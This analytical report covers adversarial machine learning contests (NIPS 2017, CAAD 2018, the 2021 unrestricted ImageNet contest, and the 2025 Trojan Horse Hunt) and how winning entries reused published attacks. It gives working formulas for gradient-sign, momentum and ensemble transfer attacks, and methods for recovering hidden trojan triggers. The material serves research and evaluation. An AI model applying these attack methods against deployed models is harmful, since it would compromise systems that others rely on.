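# Published attack code and papers in adversarial machine learning competitions

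## Attack contests and the published material entrants start from

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. Since at least 2017, companies and public agencies have run open contests in the field. Entrants try to make a model fail or to find a flaw the organisers have hidden in it. The organisers rank entrants by success.

Entrants usually start from existing papers that describe attacks, software libraries that implement them, and downloadable models to practise on. This material is the contest's prior art. A high rank may reflect a new idea, but it may equally reflect a good combination of old ones or weeks of tuning, and readers can't tell which from the ranking table. A contest that only re-ranks known attacks still measures how exposed a model is to them, but it gives little reason to think that the model would survive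 an attacker with a new idea.

### Three contest formats

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice, which an image classifier then mislabels. Contest organisers have to define "slightly" as a number. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. Entrants could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, depending on the batch. In one track, they had to make the classifier give any wrong label (an untargeted attack). In another, they had to make it give a particular wrong label chosen by the organisers (a targeted attack), which is much harder.

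Teams in that contest uploaded programs through Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 images that no entrant had seen, then ran every defence on the altered images. Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. An untargeted attack earned a point each time a defence gave a wrong label, and nothing for images it failed to finish. The final round drew 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Organisers who hold the programs can rerun and compare them afterwards, which makes it much easier to trace where a score came from. Because of the time limit, a team can gain places simply by making a known attack faster.

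In other contests, entrants submit only their answers. For the Trojan Horse Hunt, which the European Space Agency ran in 2025, the organisers planted a trojan in each of 45 models that forecast spacecraft telemetry. A trojan is hidden behaviour set off by an input pattern called the trigger. When the trigger appeared in its input, each of these models repeated the pattern in its forecast. Entrants received the models and uploaded a file of numbers that reconstructed every trigger as three channels of 75 values. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 triggers were used for a public leaderboard, visible during the contest, and the other 30 for a private leaderboard that determined the final ranking. The organisers allowed three submissions a day to discourage teams from tuning their answers to the public score. The weakness of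 this format is that the submitted numbers do not show how a team found them, and Kotowski and colleagues could collect details of the method for only 7 of the top 14 teams.

In the third format, live prompting, entrants type messages to a running language model and try to make it do something it should refuse. The attack may be a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model break its own rules) or a prompt injection (text in the model's input that makes it follow an outsider's instructions). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists direct prompting and indirect prompt injection among the main classes of attack on generative systems. Most of what entrants can borrow here is wording, which they can copy in seconds without programming.

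### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker can read the target model's weights. A black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who can probe the model this way from those who cannot. Real cases often fall between white-box and black-box. NIST uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows, for example, a model's architecture but not its parameters.

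In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model builds the attack on a model they do have, called the surrogate, and then uses it on the target. This works because separately trained models tend to make similar mistakes, but it doesn't work reliably. Kurakin and colleagues put the proportion of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

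The rules of the 2017 contest made it strictly black-box, with no probing, but many defenders built on the same few downloadable classifiers. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won both attack tracks of a follow-up contest the next year, write in *CAAD 2018* that the best targeted attack of 2017 did not transfer to unfamiliar models at all. It won by attacking the classifiers that most defenders used, whose public weights made part of the contest effectively white-box.

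### The fast gradient sign method

Most image attacks in these contests descend from one short formula, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Here x is the original input and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each input value, the gradient ∇J gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and moves every input value by the full permitted amount ε in the direction that raises the loss.

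A simple example is a classifier with two features that answers "yes" when the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. The input (0.6, 0.9) has a score of 0.3, and its correct answer is "yes". With the usual logistic loss, the gradient there is about (−0.85, 0.43), so lowering x₁ or raising x₂ increases the loss. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient. With ε = 0.2, it moves the input to (0.4, 1.1), where the score is −0.3 and the answer flips to "no". The other three ways of shifting both features by 0.2 leave the answer at "yes".

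The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights: 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. That sum grows with the number of features. With 1,000 features of the same average weight, an ε of 0.0004 would lower the score by the same amount, and a photograph has many thousands of pixel values. For a linear model like this one, no other change within the limit lowers the score more. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

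A deep network is only roughly linear, so the most harmful direction changes as the input moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α·sign(∇J(xₙ)))

The step size is α, and Clip keeps every value within ε of the original. In the example above, with α = 0.1, the first step reaches (0.5, 1.0), where the score is zero, and the second reaches (0.4, 1.1). A third step would exceed the ε limit, and Clip would return it to (0.4, 1.1). So on a linear model the iterated form does no better than the single step.

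Iterating an attack makes it stronger against the network it was built on but can make it weaker against others. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) built attacks on one image classifier, Inception v3, and also tested them on another, Inception v4. The single-step attack fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time, and the iterated attack fooled it every time. On Inception v4, the single-step attack succeeded 28.2% of the time and the iterated attack 22.8%. They attribute the iterated attack's lower rate to overfitting to the model it was built on. Much of the winning work in 2017 and 2018 went into making iterated attacks succeed more often on unseen models.

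### What each kind of public material saves

An entrant can take the principle of an attack from a published paper, but still has to choose details that suit the contest, such as how many steps to take and which surrogate model to attack.

Published code spares entrants from implementing known attacks themselves. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents CleverHans, an attack library in which one function call runs the fast gradient sign method. Tested code also makes a failed attack easier to interpret, because when entrants write their own, it is hard to tell whether the method is weak or the code has a bug.

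Entrants who reuse published model weights avoid training, which is often the step that takes the most resources. The 2017 organisers chose a familiar image classification task partly so that competitors could reuse existing classifiers and spend their time on the adversarial problem. The availability of weights can also determine which method a team uses. For the untargeted track of CAAD 2018, Sharma and colleagues used a generator, a network that turns a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. They found no successfully trained generator for the targeted track and lacked the resources to train one, so they went back to an iterated attack.

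Earlier winners' write-ups save entrants experiments by recording which published ideas worked under contest conditions and where the winning entry was still weak. The NIPS 2017 rules required open-source submissions, so Sharma and colleagues could start from the winning attacks, and they focused mainly on the failure of targeted attacks to transfer. But an attack that won one contest may not win the next. They entered the 2017 untargeted winner in a development round of the 2018 contest, after cutting its steps from 10 to 7 to meet a tighter time limit, and it placed seventh.

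During a contest, some entrants post notebooks, which are runnable documents of code and notes. Copying one saves other entrants nearly all the work. A notebook already fits the exact task and often comes with a known score, so whoever copies it starts level with its author. It is not strictly prior art, because it did not exist when the contest opened. The Trojan Horse Hunt produced 38 public notebooks.

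Organisers also provide a starter kit of code, data and example entries, and usually a baseline, which is an entry they supply or score themselves as a reference point. Beating a baseline is weak evidence of originality. The best untargeted baseline in 2017 was the single-step method from 2014, although papers on iterated attacks and on attacking several surrogates together had already been published. The baseline scored 0.346 and 43 entries beat it, with the winner scoring 0.782.

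### Four grades of contribution

An entrant's additions to this material can range from nothing to a new principle. They fall into four grades, and CAAD 2018 has examples of three.

- Reuse unchanged: the entrant runs a known attack as it stands. The resubmitted 2017 winner belongs here, since the only alteration was the one that the time limit forced.
- Engineering refinement: the gain comes from tuning, speed, more compute or a better implementation, with no new component. Sharma and colleagues' untargeted entry took a generator built for a maximum change of 16 and doubled its output, because the 2018 rules allowed 32.
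- Recombination: the entrant arranges components in a new way, each of them already published. In their targeted work the same team put random resizing and padding, which a leading 2017 defence had used against attackers, inside an iterated attack.
- New method: the entry has a component or principle that the prior art for that task lacks.

The doubled generator took first place. An entry's grade is separate from its rank, and a well-judged multiplication by two may win a contest.

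The 2017 winner is hard to classify as either a new method or a recombination of existing ones. Dong and colleagues added momentum, a textbook technique for training networks, to the iterated attack, so that each step follows a decaying sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. With the decay factor at zero, the attack reduces to the ordinary iterated form. A sceptic could fairly call the entry a combination of two published techniques.

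Whether a method counts as new here depends on the words "for that task". Momentum was in the literature on optimisation but not in the prior art on adversarial attacks, and entrants could not have learned from that prior art that it would help an attack transfer. On that reading, the 2017 winner counts as a new method, if a modest one. So does the blur filter, a standard image-processing tool that Sharma and colleagues applied to the gradient in their targeted attack, provided that no earlier attack had used it. Nearly every new method is borrowed from somewhere, so someone who defines the task more broadly, as gradient-based optimisation in general, will find fewer new methods in the same results.

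### The share of the gain

Grades are judgements, and it helps to set a number beside them. The share of the gain is the distance from a trivial entry to a public entry, divided by the distance from the trivial entry to the winner:

share = (public − trivial) / (winner − trivial)

A share of 1 means the public entry did as well as the winner, and a share of 0 means it did no better than an entry that took no work. The formula works whether higher or lower scores are better.

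The Trojan Horse Hunt scored entries by the average error of the reconstructed trigger as a fraction of the trigger's range, so lower was better. A file of zeros scored 0.17306, the organisers' baseline 0.15039 and the winner 0.04428. The baseline therefore achieved about 18% of the winner's improvement over the file of zeros (0.02267 / 0.12878).

That figure depends on the metric's scale. If halving the error is equally hard at every level, the scores should be compared on a logarithmic scale, and the share drops to about 10%. The figure depends even more on which public entry is used. Kotowski and colleagues report that only 14 teams improved on one notebook that an entrant had posted. The team in fourteenth place scored 0.09813, so the notebook did no better than that, and its share could be as high as 58%. Neither entry is strictly prior art, since the organisers released their baseline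 code a month into the contest. The share for what was public on the opening day is unknown.

The target also affects how much a new entry improves on an older attack. Before CAAD 2018, Sharma and colleagues tested the 2017 untargeted winner and their new generator entry against seven models and defences. Against the defence that had won in 2017, the error rate was 1.7% on unaltered images (the trivial score), 69.9% with the older attack and 100% with the new entry. The older attack's share of the new entry's gain over the trivial score was therefore 69%. Across all seven targets, this share ranged from 57% to 100%.

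The generator that beat the 2017 winner was itself a published technique, and a team using a generator had come fourth in 2017. If the formula had used that technique as its public entry, most of the remaining gap would probably have disappeared, so the gap is not evidence of originality.

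## How winning entries in image-attack tournaments were built

The NIPS 2017 contest ran from July to 1 October, with three optional development rounds. Kurakin and colleagues gave entrants 1,000 images to practise on and kept another 5,000 secret for the final. They collected new images for both sets so that nobody could tune a program to a familiar public dataset.

### The 2017 scores

An untargeted attack's score was the fraction of cases in which a defence mislabelled one of its images:

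score(a) = (1 / |D|N) · Σ_d Σ_k [d(a(I_k)) ≠ y_k]

D is the set of defences, N is the number of images, and y_k is the correct label of image I_k. The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For targeted attacks, the statement is that the defence gave the label the organisers had chosen. A defence counted only if it processed every image. The raw point totals imply that 105 of the 107 defences did, so each attack had 525,000 chances to score.

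The leading untargeted entries and the organisers' best baseline scored as follows. The worst-case column gives each attack's success rate against the defence that resisted it best.

| Rank | Team | Score | Worst-case score | Median seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.782 | 0.136 | 423 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 0.777 | 0.341 | 421 |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 0.272 | 497 |
| 4 | iwiwi | 0.769 | 0.135 | 76 |
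| 5 | toshi_k | 0.756 | 0.332 | 448 |
| 44 | Baseline (fast gradient sign method) | 0.346 | 0.017 | 17 |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, also won the targeted track with a score of 0.402. The second-place team scored 0.369 and the fifth-place team 0.348. The best targeted baseline, an iterated attack, came 24th with 0.200.

In both tracks the winner scored about twice as much as the baseline, but that gap overstates how much was new. The untargeted baseline took a single gradient step and used 17 of the 500 seconds allowed per batch, although papers had already described iterated attacks and attacks on several models at once. The 0.436 gap between this baseline and the winner therefore includes three years of published progress and about 25 times as much computing. The top five entries scored within 0.026 of each other, or 6% of that gap.

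The comparison is fairer for targeted attacks because the targeted baseline already used iteration. But TSAIL says in the organisers' report that it observed no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it aimed at several widely used public classifiers. That was a good guess about what defenders would build on, but we can learn little about attack methods from it.

### The winning attack, part by part

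TSAIL's untargeted entry combines iterated gradient steps with momentum and attacks an ensemble of eight downloadable models at once, since an image that fools several models is more likely to fool an unseen one. Of these techniques, only momentum was new to adversarial attacks. Dong and colleagues, who include most of the team, give the update as two lines:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)

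The running total g starts at zero. At each step, the attack multiplies g by the decay factor μ. It then divides the current gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because gradients vary a lot in size from one step to the next, and adds the result to g. Finally, it moves each pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of the matching entry in g. With T steps and α = ε/T, no pixel value can change by more than the permitted ε.

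Suppose that over four steps the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 5, −2, 4 and −3, in arbitrary units. The ordinary iterated attack uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves the value up, down, up and down, and the value ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 5, 3, 7 and 4. All four are positive, so the value moves up at every step and reaches the limit.

Dong and colleagues think that momentum helps because steadier steps carry the image past quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share. They found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. Another possible explanation they mention is that steadier steps change the image more overall, as the example illustrates, and larger changes may transfer better. When they tried values of μ from 0 to 2, the attack transferred best near 1, where it adds up all past gradients.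 The contest entry used μ = 1 and ten steps.

The same paper includes experiments that separate the effect of momentum from the effect of the ensemble. Dong and colleagues attacked single surrogate models with and without momentum, then attacked three surrogates together in the same two ways, always testing on a model outside the set. The table gives success rates in percent, and the single-surrogate columns are averages over the three models in the ensemble.

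| Unseen target | One surrogate | One surrogate, momentum | Three surrogates | Three surrogates, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 33.4 | 63.0 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Inception v4 | 22.1 | 53.3 | 61.0 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 21.9 | 49.2 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 19.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 69.6 |

Against Inception v4, the two techniques together add 59 points. Momentum contributes 31 of those points if it is added first and 20 if it is added after the ensemble. Across the four targets, momentum contributes between 29% and 54% of the joint gain, depending on the target and the order. When each technique was used alone, the ensemble, which had already been published, beat momentum, which was new, on three targets and nearly tied with it on the fourth.

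TSAIL also refined the ensemble by averaging the models' logits instead of their predicted probabilities, as earlier work had done. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. In attacks that already used momentum, this change added 2.6 to 4.6 points on the same four targets.

Momentum helped more against adversarially trained models, whose training data included adversarial examples, than against the four undefended classifiers. In tests where attacks were built on six surrogate models and tried on a held-out adversarially trained model, adding momentum roughly doubled the success rate, from 18.6% to 37.6% on one target and from 9.9% to 23.3% on another.

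Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, later reran the winning configuration with and without momentum against the contest's top three defences of 2017 and three official baselines. The average success rate was 62.4% without momentum and 66.4% with it. This small difference understates the effect of momentum, because all three baselines were among the eight models the attack used as surrogates, and it fooled them about 97% of the time either way. On the top three defences alone, momentum raised the average from 26.8% to 35.7%. The published techniques without momentum therefore reached 94% of the winner's success rate on the full set and 75% on the strongest defences.

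How well each of those figures represents the whole contest depends on how many of the 105 defences resembled the public models. Several of the best were built on those models. The second-place defence, from a team that included most of the Xie paper's authors, took a downloadable adversarially trained model and randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, which required no further training. It scored 0.924, while the same public model on its own, the organisers' best baseline defence, scored 0.773 and came 56th. The fourth-place defence put a 2-by-2 median filter, a standard noise remover, in front of several public adversarially trained models and scored 0.912.

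### Second and fourth place

Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile, who entered alone, scored within 0.005 of the winner without using momentum. Huang's attack alters the image in repeated steps against seven public classifiers. At each step it applies small random projective transformations, which shift the image's perspective, and averages the gradients over a few of the transformed versions. An image that stays adversarial under these distortions depends less on the exact details of the seven classifiers.

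Huang called using random projective transformations a natural idea, but knew of no earlier work on attacking image classifiers that described it. Xie and colleagues cite a related method for making adversarial images robust to transformations, but it requires access to the target model's weights. On the grades used in this report, the transformations are either a modest new method or a recombination, and it is hard to say which.

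The rest of Huang's entry consists of engineering refinements. Models without a defence were usually fooled after three or four steps, while adversarially trained ones took longer, so continuing to attack models that had already been fooled achieved little. Huang chose the size of each step, and which models to attack in it, by trial and error on the 1,000 development images. Similarly, FatFingers, which came third in the targeted track, dropped a model from a step once the loss showed that the model was fooled. Random transformations sharply reduced Huang's success in the targeted track, even on the surrogates, so Huang left them out.

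The iwiwi team, from Preferred Networks, took fourth place with a generator, the same kind of network that Sharma's team used the following year. The team trained it in advance, so most of the computation happened before the timed run. The program took a median of 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for the winner, but the rules only set a maximum time and gave no points for speed.

The team extended the published design with a hard limit on the change to each pixel, a much larger network and more computing power. The generator also produced a separate output for each of 13 sizes of permitted change, and took the gradient from the strongest public defence as an extra input. Its images lose fine texture and gain a pattern like a jigsaw puzzle, and the classifiers then tend to label them "jigsaw puzzle".

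First, second and fourth place relied on three different main ideas, and their scores differ by 0.013. Each team attacked seven or eight public models at once, and all three entries shared four of these, including two adversarially trained ones. If momentum had been decisive, an attack without it should have fallen further behind. The scores fit better with the view that most of an entry's success came from a well-chosen ensemble and that any of several additions could supply the rest.

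It is unclear whether a lead of half a point is meaningful. When Xie and colleagues repeated the winning attack, its success rate on their six targets was 2.2 points above the official figure. They attributed the difference to the random choice of permitted change for each batch. But the organisers gave every attack the same permitted change on a given batch, so much of that variation would have shifted all the entries' scores in the same direction. The ranking may therefore be more reliable than the rerun suggests, though nobody repeated the final to check.

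### Average and worst-case scores

The organisers ranked attacks by their average over all defences. After the contest they also computed a worst-case score:

worst(a) = (1/N) · min_d Σ_k [d(a(I_k)) ≠ y_k]

Huang's attack had the best worst-case score, 0.341, followed by 0.332 for toshi_k's, which was fifth on the average. The contest winner scored 0.136. A third ranking, which an outsider computed with a method similar to PageRank (originally a way to rank web pages), put iwiwi first. Kurakin and colleagues take this as a sign that iwiwi's generator worked especially well against strong defences, but that is hard to reconcile with its worst-case score of 0.135, the lowest in the top five. All three metrics are reasonable, yet each ranked a different attack first, and the three attacks had different main ideas.

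The winning attack had a low worst-case score because its team, TSAIL, had also entered a defence trained on similar attacks. That defence won its own track, and the official results that Xie and colleagues quote show TSAIL's attack fooling it 13.6% of the time. This matches the attack's worst-case score, which depends only on the defence that resists it best. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes how the team trained the defence on images from 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterated attacks on ensembles, like the one it entered.

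The average also hides weaknesses. TSAIL's defence correctly classified 95.3% of adversarial images on average, but only 11.8% against one attack. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, ranked only 24th. The worst-case column is probably a better guide to which techniques would threaten a well-defended system, and it ranks random transformations above momentum.

### The 2021 unrestricted contest

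In March 2018, less than six months after the contest closed, Xie and colleagues published a method that added the random resizing and padding from their defence to the winning attack, so that each gradient step used a randomly altered copy of the image. This raised the winning configuration's average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0% on their six targets, and from 35.7% to 51.4% on the top three defences.

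*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), which shares four authors with the momentum paper, describes an attack that aims to fool a model on many slightly shifted copies of an image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so the attack approximates the result by smoothing one gradient with a fixed filter, much as Sharma and colleagues had done with their blur filter in 2018. Combined with random resizing and padding, it fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. By 2021 an entrant could download code for momentum, random inputs and smoothed gradients, which work together in a single update formula.

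Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes invisible. Their 2021 contest set no limit on the change to each pixel, so entrants could visibly alter an image, for example its colours or textures, as long as people could still see what it showed.

The organisers used 15,000 images that the target models classified correctly, 5,000 for each of three stages. In the first two stages, entrants uploaded altered images and a program scored them:

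score = 100 × success rate × naturalness × similarity

The organisers measured naturalness with a standard statistic for how much the altered images, taken as a set, differed from the clean set. They measured similarity by comparing each altered image with its original, using the internal features of a trained network. They included similarity mainly to stop entrants from submitting adversarial images found online. The second stage lasted seven days and used new, larger target models, which put attacks tuned to the first set at a disadvantage. Twenty teams reached the final, ten by score and ten that experts chose from the teams ranked below them.

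In the final stage, teams submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on images that no entrant had seen. People then judged every image that had fooled the target. Five annotators voted on whether its meaning had survived, and five rated its quality on a five-level scale:

final score = Σ meaning × (quality / 5)

The sum includes only the successful images. Meaning is 1 if the majority found the image's meaning unchanged and 0 otherwise, and quality is the average rating, with 5 as the best. The written description of the levels reverses this scale, but the formula makes sense only with 5 as the best. A perfect entry would have scored 5,000.

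The contest received 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams, according to the organisers. The winners give the number of teams as 1,559, perhaps because they counted everyone who registered. The top five were:

| Rank and team | Fooled in stage 1 (%) | Fooled in stage 2 (%) | Final score | Reused techniques | The team's addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AdvRandom | 87.0 | 82.8 | 2,210 | Momentum, random inputs, smoothed gradient | A separate limit for each image |
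| 2. GoodAdv | 46.1 | 76.0 | 2,114 | An older loss function | Changes to the image's frequencies |
| 3. DemiguiseWoo | 92.8 | 76.6 | 1,861 | Momentum, random inputs, smoothed gradient | Penalties for visible change |
| 4. Advers | 95.1 | 80.0 | 1,816 | Random inputs, smoothed gradient | Averaged gradients |
| 5. fangzheng00 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 1,805 | Random inputs, smoothed gradient, perhaps momentum | Rotation |

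Human scoring changed the order considerably. GoodAdv had succeeded on the fewest images of the five in both earlier stages, but it came second because its images looked good. In the final, Advers succeeded on 95.5% of the images and came fourth, while the winner's published quality figure implies that it succeeded on only about 78%. The winner's successful images had an average rating of 2.85, compared with a calculated 1.90 for Advers.

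### What the 2021 entries took from 2017

Four of the top five teams built on the line of work that began with the 2017 contest. All four smoothed the gradient and used random resizing or padding, which came from a 2017 defence. The first- and third-place teams certainly used momentum, which was new in the 2017 contest. The fifth-place team named it as a source, but its printed formula has no momentum term, so two or three teams used it. Advers deliberately dropped momentum because it made the changes to the images easier to see.

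Of the five entries, GoodAdv departs furthest from the 2017 family. Its attack converts the image into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplies each frequency by a weight, and converts it back. It uses gradients to find weights that make the classifier fail. People notice changes in fine detail less than broad changes, so the attack adjusts the high frequencies faster than the low ones. All colour channels share the same weights, which prevents obvious colour shifts. GoodAdv finished 4% behind the winner.

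The freedom to make visible changes had little effect on the others. The first-, fourth- and fifth-place entries all kept a limit on the change to each pixel, as in 2017, although no rule required one. Advers tried several kinds of attack in the first stage and kept pixel noise because it had the highest machine score. The organisers wanted new kinds of attack, but the score rewarded both success and closeness to the original image, which suited pixel noise very well. Entrants could also draw on four years of published work on tuning it.

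One of the additions, which Advers called gradient refining, averaged the gradients of nine randomly transformed copies of the image at each step to cancel the noise that random inputs bring. Huang's 2017 entry had also averaged gradients over several random transformations at each step. The transformations differ and the 2021 version adds smoothing, but the central operation is the same, and the organisers' report on the earlier contest described it in 2018.

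The winner's addition is more plausibly new for this task. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, describe how their AdvRandom entry set a noise limit for each image. They split their surrogates into two groups, one to attack and one for validation. The attack starts with a small limit and stops if the validation models give the correct label a probability below 1%. Otherwise it moves to the next larger limit in the sequence 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64. Images that are easy to attack therefore get very little noise, which the human judges rewarded.

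In 2017, Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial image to training a model. In their comparison, the surrogate models are the training data, and transfer to other models corresponds to performance on new data. They suggested that other training techniques might carry over. Randomly altering the inputs corresponds to adding altered copies of images to the training data. Liu and colleagues later added the counterpart of a validation set, the data developers hold back to decide when to stop training.

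The fifth-place entry, fangzheng00, gives a rough idea of how much the addition helped. It combined published techniques, added only rotation, and used a fixed limit of 16. It fooled 78.4% of the final images, about as many as the winner, but its images had an average rating of 2.30. It scored 1,805 to the winner's 2,210, or 82% as much, on a scale where unaltered images would have scored zero. The two teams used different surrogates, which may account for part of the gap.

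Liu and colleagues report a cleaner comparison on 1,000 other images, using the same surrogates throughout and a reward for small changes in place of human judges. The combination of momentum, random inputs and smoothed gradients scored 7.33 at its best fixed limit and 9.42 with the new method's separate limit for each image, so the public share is 78%. It was 75% and 78% when they divided the surrogates in two other ways. These results slightly overstate the new method's advantage, because the team chose its stopping threshold by checking results on the target model, which contest entrants could not do in the final. When Admix, another published attack that blends in parts of other images, replaced momentum, the score at a fixed limit was 8.50, which raises the public share to 90%.

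## What happened when entrants shared code in a 2025 trojan contest

Entrants in the Trojan Horse Hunt, which ran on Kaggle from 29 May to 29 August 2025, had far less to start from than entrants in the image tournaments, who could download working attacks on the first day. Researchers had published many methods for finding trojans in image classifiers, but almost nothing on recovering a trigger from a forecasting model. Kotowski and colleagues blame much of the contest's difficulty on this gap. One entrant published some of the most useful material while the contest was running.

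This was an auditing task in which entrants looked for a flaw the organisers had planted. They did not have to make a model fail, but the task is analogous to an attack contest because they searched the way a white-box attacker does, by changing an input, measuring the model's response, and adjusting the input again.

The analogy is weaker for scoring, because an attacker can use any input that causes the fault, while these entrants had to recover the exact pattern the organisers had used. Trigger 20, a short burst of waves, also set off its model when shifted slightly in time. A shifted copy would have been enough for an attacker, but the top three teams all lost points for centring the burst imperfectly.

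### One notebook and the teams around it

Of the 1,396 people who registered, only 230 submitted anything. They formed 217 teams, made 1,520 submissions and published 38 notebooks. Half of the teams did no better than a file of zeros, and 34%, or about 74 teams, beat the organisers' baseline. Kotowski and colleagues attribute the 34% largely to a public notebook posted by an entrant called MichaelHiggins212, which only 14 teams improved on.

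The notebook runs an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a pool of candidates over many rounds and keeps the best. It starts from 33 simple shapes, then flips and shifts the result to improve it. Finally, it sets a channel to zero if the model shows no clear response there. The notebook scored 0.09815, so its exact share of the gain is:

share = (0.17306 − 0.09815) / (0.17306 − 0.04428) = 0.07491 / 0.12878 = 58.2%

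The table compares it with other entries whose code is public. The logarithmic column treats each halving of the error as equally hard.

| Entry | Error | Share of the gain | Share on a logarithmic scale | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File of zeros | 0.17306 | 0% | 0% | none |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.15039 | 18% | 10% | 42 min |
| Public notebook | 0.09815 | 58% | 42% | 7 h 9 min |
| ESA Sports (2nd) | 0.05131 | 95% | 89% | 1 h 2 min |
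| AmbrosM (1st) | 0.04428 | 100% | 100% | 13 h 7 min |

The notebook's reconstructions were still poor. It missed four triggers completely, got the shapes of eight others badly wrong and underestimated many amplitudes. It would be much less than 58% as useful as the winning entry to an auditor who had to decide whether a pattern was malicious.

The evidence of copying is also weaker than the 34% figure suggests. According to Kotowski and colleagues, 16 of the roughly 74 teams that beat the baseline, those ranked 15th to 30th, copied the notebook's solution. Another 44 or so beat the baseline but scored worse than the notebook. They may have adapted it badly, used a different notebook, or worked alone.

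Some of the 14 teams that ranked above the notebook probably used it or something like it. The teams in 13th and 14th place scored 0.09811 and 0.09813, so close to the notebook's 0.09815 that they may have submitted its solution with small changes. The notebook's author came 11th with a separate score of 0.09485.

The eighth-place entrant, Alejandro Mosquera, combined an original reconstruction with the top public notebooks in a weighted ensemble and scored 0.08538, a share of 68%. Kotowski and colleagues do not name those notebooks. They also do not describe the methods behind third to sixth place, so it is unknown how many leading teams worked without shared code.

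Ensembling could help because teams failed on different triggers. The winner had the best reconstruction for 12 of the 30 private triggers, including one on which 170 teams tied, and other teams did better on the rest. Picking the best submitted reconstruction of each trigger would have given an average error of about 0.016, roughly a third of the winner's, but no entrant could have done this without knowing the answers. A team that only copied a notebook could not improve on that notebook's reconstructions.

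### Grading the winner's steps

Write f(x) for a poisoned model's forecast from input x, and δ for a candidate trigger. The model's response to the candidate is the change in the forecast:

G(δ) = f(x + δ) − f(x)

The response to the true trigger T is approximately T, because the model repeats its trigger in the forecast. The organisers had told entrants about this behaviour, and AmbrosM's method depends on it.

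AmbrosM started with a global search over 35 candidate shapes, including lines, steps and square waves. AmbrosM assumed that people had designed the triggers by hand and chosen simple, conspicuous patterns. The program tried the shapes in different combinations of channels and at five positions, with amplitudes based on an example in the contest documentation.

The idea of probing the models with predefined patterns was already public. Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025) write in their contest announcement, *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, that they had first tried this themselves, and they dismiss it as naive and not scalable. The popular notebook also searched from a list of shapes. This step is an engineering refinement, and it succeeded partly through a correct guess about how the organisers worked.

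The second step, also an engineering refinement, was a local search. The program tried 16 kinds of small change, such as scaling, tilting and squeezing, to improve the best candidate.

Gradient descent then adjusted the individual values of the candidate to minimise a loss:

L(δ) = −‖G(δ)‖ / (‖G(δ) − δ‖^1.3 + 0.0001)

The numerator measures the size of the model's response, and the denominator measures how much that response differs from the candidate. If the response has size 1, reducing the mismatch from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the loss from about −2.5 to −20. An empty candidate and its response are both zero, so they match perfectly, but the numerator is also zero and the loss takes its worst value.

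The organisers' baseline optimises for similar goals using a weighted sum instead of a ratio. The organisers adapted it from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that uses optimisation to recover triggers from image classifiers. AmbrosM's ratio is a new formula, but the approach is the same, so this step too is best graded as engineering refinement. Running the optimisation at many positions in the data made it more accurate, and the second-place team did the same.

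In the fourth step, fixed-point iteration, the program repeatedly replaced the candidate with the model's response to it. Suppose one value of the true trigger is 0.05 and each pass near it removes 60% of the remaining error. A candidate value of 0.04 then becomes 0.046 and next 0.0484. If each pass instead made the error 50% larger, 0.04 would move away from the trigger, to 0.035 and then 0.0275. The method therefore works only if each pass brings nearby candidates closer to the trigger and the earlier steps have come close enough. AmbrosM reported that the method refined some triggers very effectively, but that gradient descent was still necessary.

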